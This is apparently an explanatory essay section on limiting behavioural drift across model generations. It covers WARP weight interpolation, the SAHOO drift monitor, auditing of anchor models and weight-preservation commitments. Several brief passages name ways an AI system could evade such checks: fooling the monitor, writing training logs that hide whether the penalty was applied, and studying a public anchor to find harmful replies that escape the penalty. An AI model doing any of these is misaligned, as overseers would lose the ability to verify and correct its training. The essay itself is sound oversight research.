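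### Pulling the weights back

A different approach acts on the network's weights instead of its outputs. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, repeat three steps with Gemma 7B, an open language model:

1. They train several copies separately by reinforcement learning. Each copy's KL reference is a moving average of its own weights, which shifts slightly toward the latest weights at every step.
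2. They merge the trained copies into one model.
3. They move the merged weights part of the way back toward the starting weights, and use the result to start the next round.

The moving average is a chained reference that changes continuously. If it moves 1% of the way toward the current weights at each step, as in an example from Ramé and colleagues, the starting weights make up only 0.7% of it after 500 steps.

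Letting the reference move can improve capability considerably. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaced a fixed reference with a moving average and also changed the KL estimator. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.8% to 53.9% on olympiad problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on one test. These results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

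The third step in *WARP* is what pulls the model back. It sets

θ_new = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

where θ stands for the weights and η is between 0 and 1. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance in weights, while reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance. Moving halfway back therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter and keeps about half of the gain in reward. Doubling β would have a similar effect, but developers can try different values of η after training has finished.

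Whether moving a model's weights back toward their starting point limits drift depends on which weights count as the start. *WARP* moves the weights back toward the start of each round, which came from the previous round. If training moves the weights by Δ in the same direction every round and the move back undoes half of that (η = 0.5), the weights are 5Δ from the original after ten rounds. Only an optional final step moves them back toward the original fine-tuned model. If developers instead moved the weights halfway back to the original after every round, the distance left after each move back would never exceed Δ.

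Sokota and colleagues describe a version of their method that pulls a model's weights back toward the original ones at each update. With coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5, each update multiplies the current weights by 0.75, adds 0.25 times the original weights, and then adds the training step.

All of this requires models with the same architecture that started from the same pretrained weights. *Agentic-VLA* (2026), which averages weights to give robot-control models a better starting point, warns that averaging independently trained networks is generally fragile. A larger successor's weights don't correspond to the original's, so developers could use this method only among models built on the same base model. The method also limits behaviour only indirectly, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in weights are a much worse predictor of forgetting than KL divergence.

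### Measuring drift without a penalty

Developers could also train each model without an anchor, compare it with the original afterwards, and stop or retrain if it has moved too far. This doesn't directly reduce capability, but it limits drift only if they act on the measurement.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitor of this kind. It measures drift from the initial model, not the preceding one, so that small changes between cycles can't hide a large total. The monitor compares current replies with initial ones in four ways and combines the results into one index:

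- meaning (38% of the weight)
- the overall distribution of replies (29%)
- format and structure (21%)
- vocabulary (12%)

They set the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 from a small number of trial tasks, using people's judgements of which replies had drifted.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 189 tasks in programming, school mathematics and truthful question answering. After each attempt, it received a prompt with a description of the reply's faults and an instruction to write a better reply, for up to 20 cycles. The process stopped early if quality levelled off or seemed likely to fall, if drift crossed the threshold, or if a reply broke all of the task's explicit rules.

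| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| School mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

Truthfulness improved least and drifted most. It also accounted for all 170 rule violations, more than half of which were fabrications.

The experiment provides little evidence about successive generations, because the model only revised its replies and its weights never changed. Sahoo and colleagues also ran no comparison without the monitor, so the results can't show that it reduced drift. They give two inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that levelled off within 20 cycles, 27.5% and 91.5%. They acknowledge that the monitor would miss problems already present in the initial model, and that a system designed to evade it might succeed.

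Another weakness of the index as a measure of alignment is that it compares later replies with the first ones, so correcting a wrong answer counts as drift. Using an original base model as the reference would cause the same problem on a larger scale. Its scores would be more useful for choosing which replies people should review. For example, developers could collect the replies to which the original model assigns the lowest probability and have people separate the improvements from the bad habits.

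Retraining whenever a model fails a drift test can also make the test less reliable. Suppose a drifted model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers test 20 drifted models, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers who retrain should therefore keep some tests that they never use to choose between models.

### Who keeps the anchor?

All of these designs need someone to store the original model, set the limits, and check that training stayed within them. If AI systems run the training, the systems being constrained should not control these tasks.

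In the design with two references, the limit on the odds depends only on β_0 and the range of the reward, so a training system could adjust β_1 freely. A person or institution outside the training process would have to fix β_0 and the reward range.

Li and colleagues argue that only the person or institution responsible for a system's goal should be able to revise that goal, and that whoever approves the system's work needs the evidence, time and power to intervene. Such independence is important for an anchor because developers face commercial pressure, and those who choose the anchor's weight, β, for the best scores have often set it close to zero.

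A training log is weak evidence that the penalty was applied. If an AI system writes the log, runs with and without the penalty could leave identical records, and Li and colleagues' proof implies that no number of monitors reading only the log could tell them apart. Checking the code is not enough either, because Shah and colleagues found that one common way of adding a KL term applies no penalty on average.

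An auditor with a separate copy of the original model could directly measure how far the new model diverges from it, using prompts the training system had never seen. The auditor could confirm that nobody had altered the original by comparing its hash with a published one. A hash is a short code computed from the weights, and it would almost certainly change if any weight did.

Li and colleagues also give a rule for how often to check. Suppose each stage of training goes right with probability p, given that the earlier stages did, and developers want a probability of at least τ that all the stages between two checks go right. They can then run at most ln τ/ln p stages between checks. If p is 95%, a τ of 50% allows 13 stages, but a τ of 90% allows only two.

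Storing the weights is the easiest part. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small, low-cost first step. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, in January 2026. It lists concerns about retiring models, including harm to users, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and to the models' own welfare.

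This commitment does not clearly cover base models. A base model that Anthropic used only to make an assistant is not publicly released and may not count as deployed for significant internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz also points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise ends if the company does, and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights in that case.

Publishing the original model would avoid dependence on one company. Many people already have copies of open base models such as Pythia, and anyone with a copy could measure how far a new model diverges from it if the new model's developer gave them access. But an AI system could also study a public anchor and learn which harmful replies are likely enough under the anchor to escape a large penalty.
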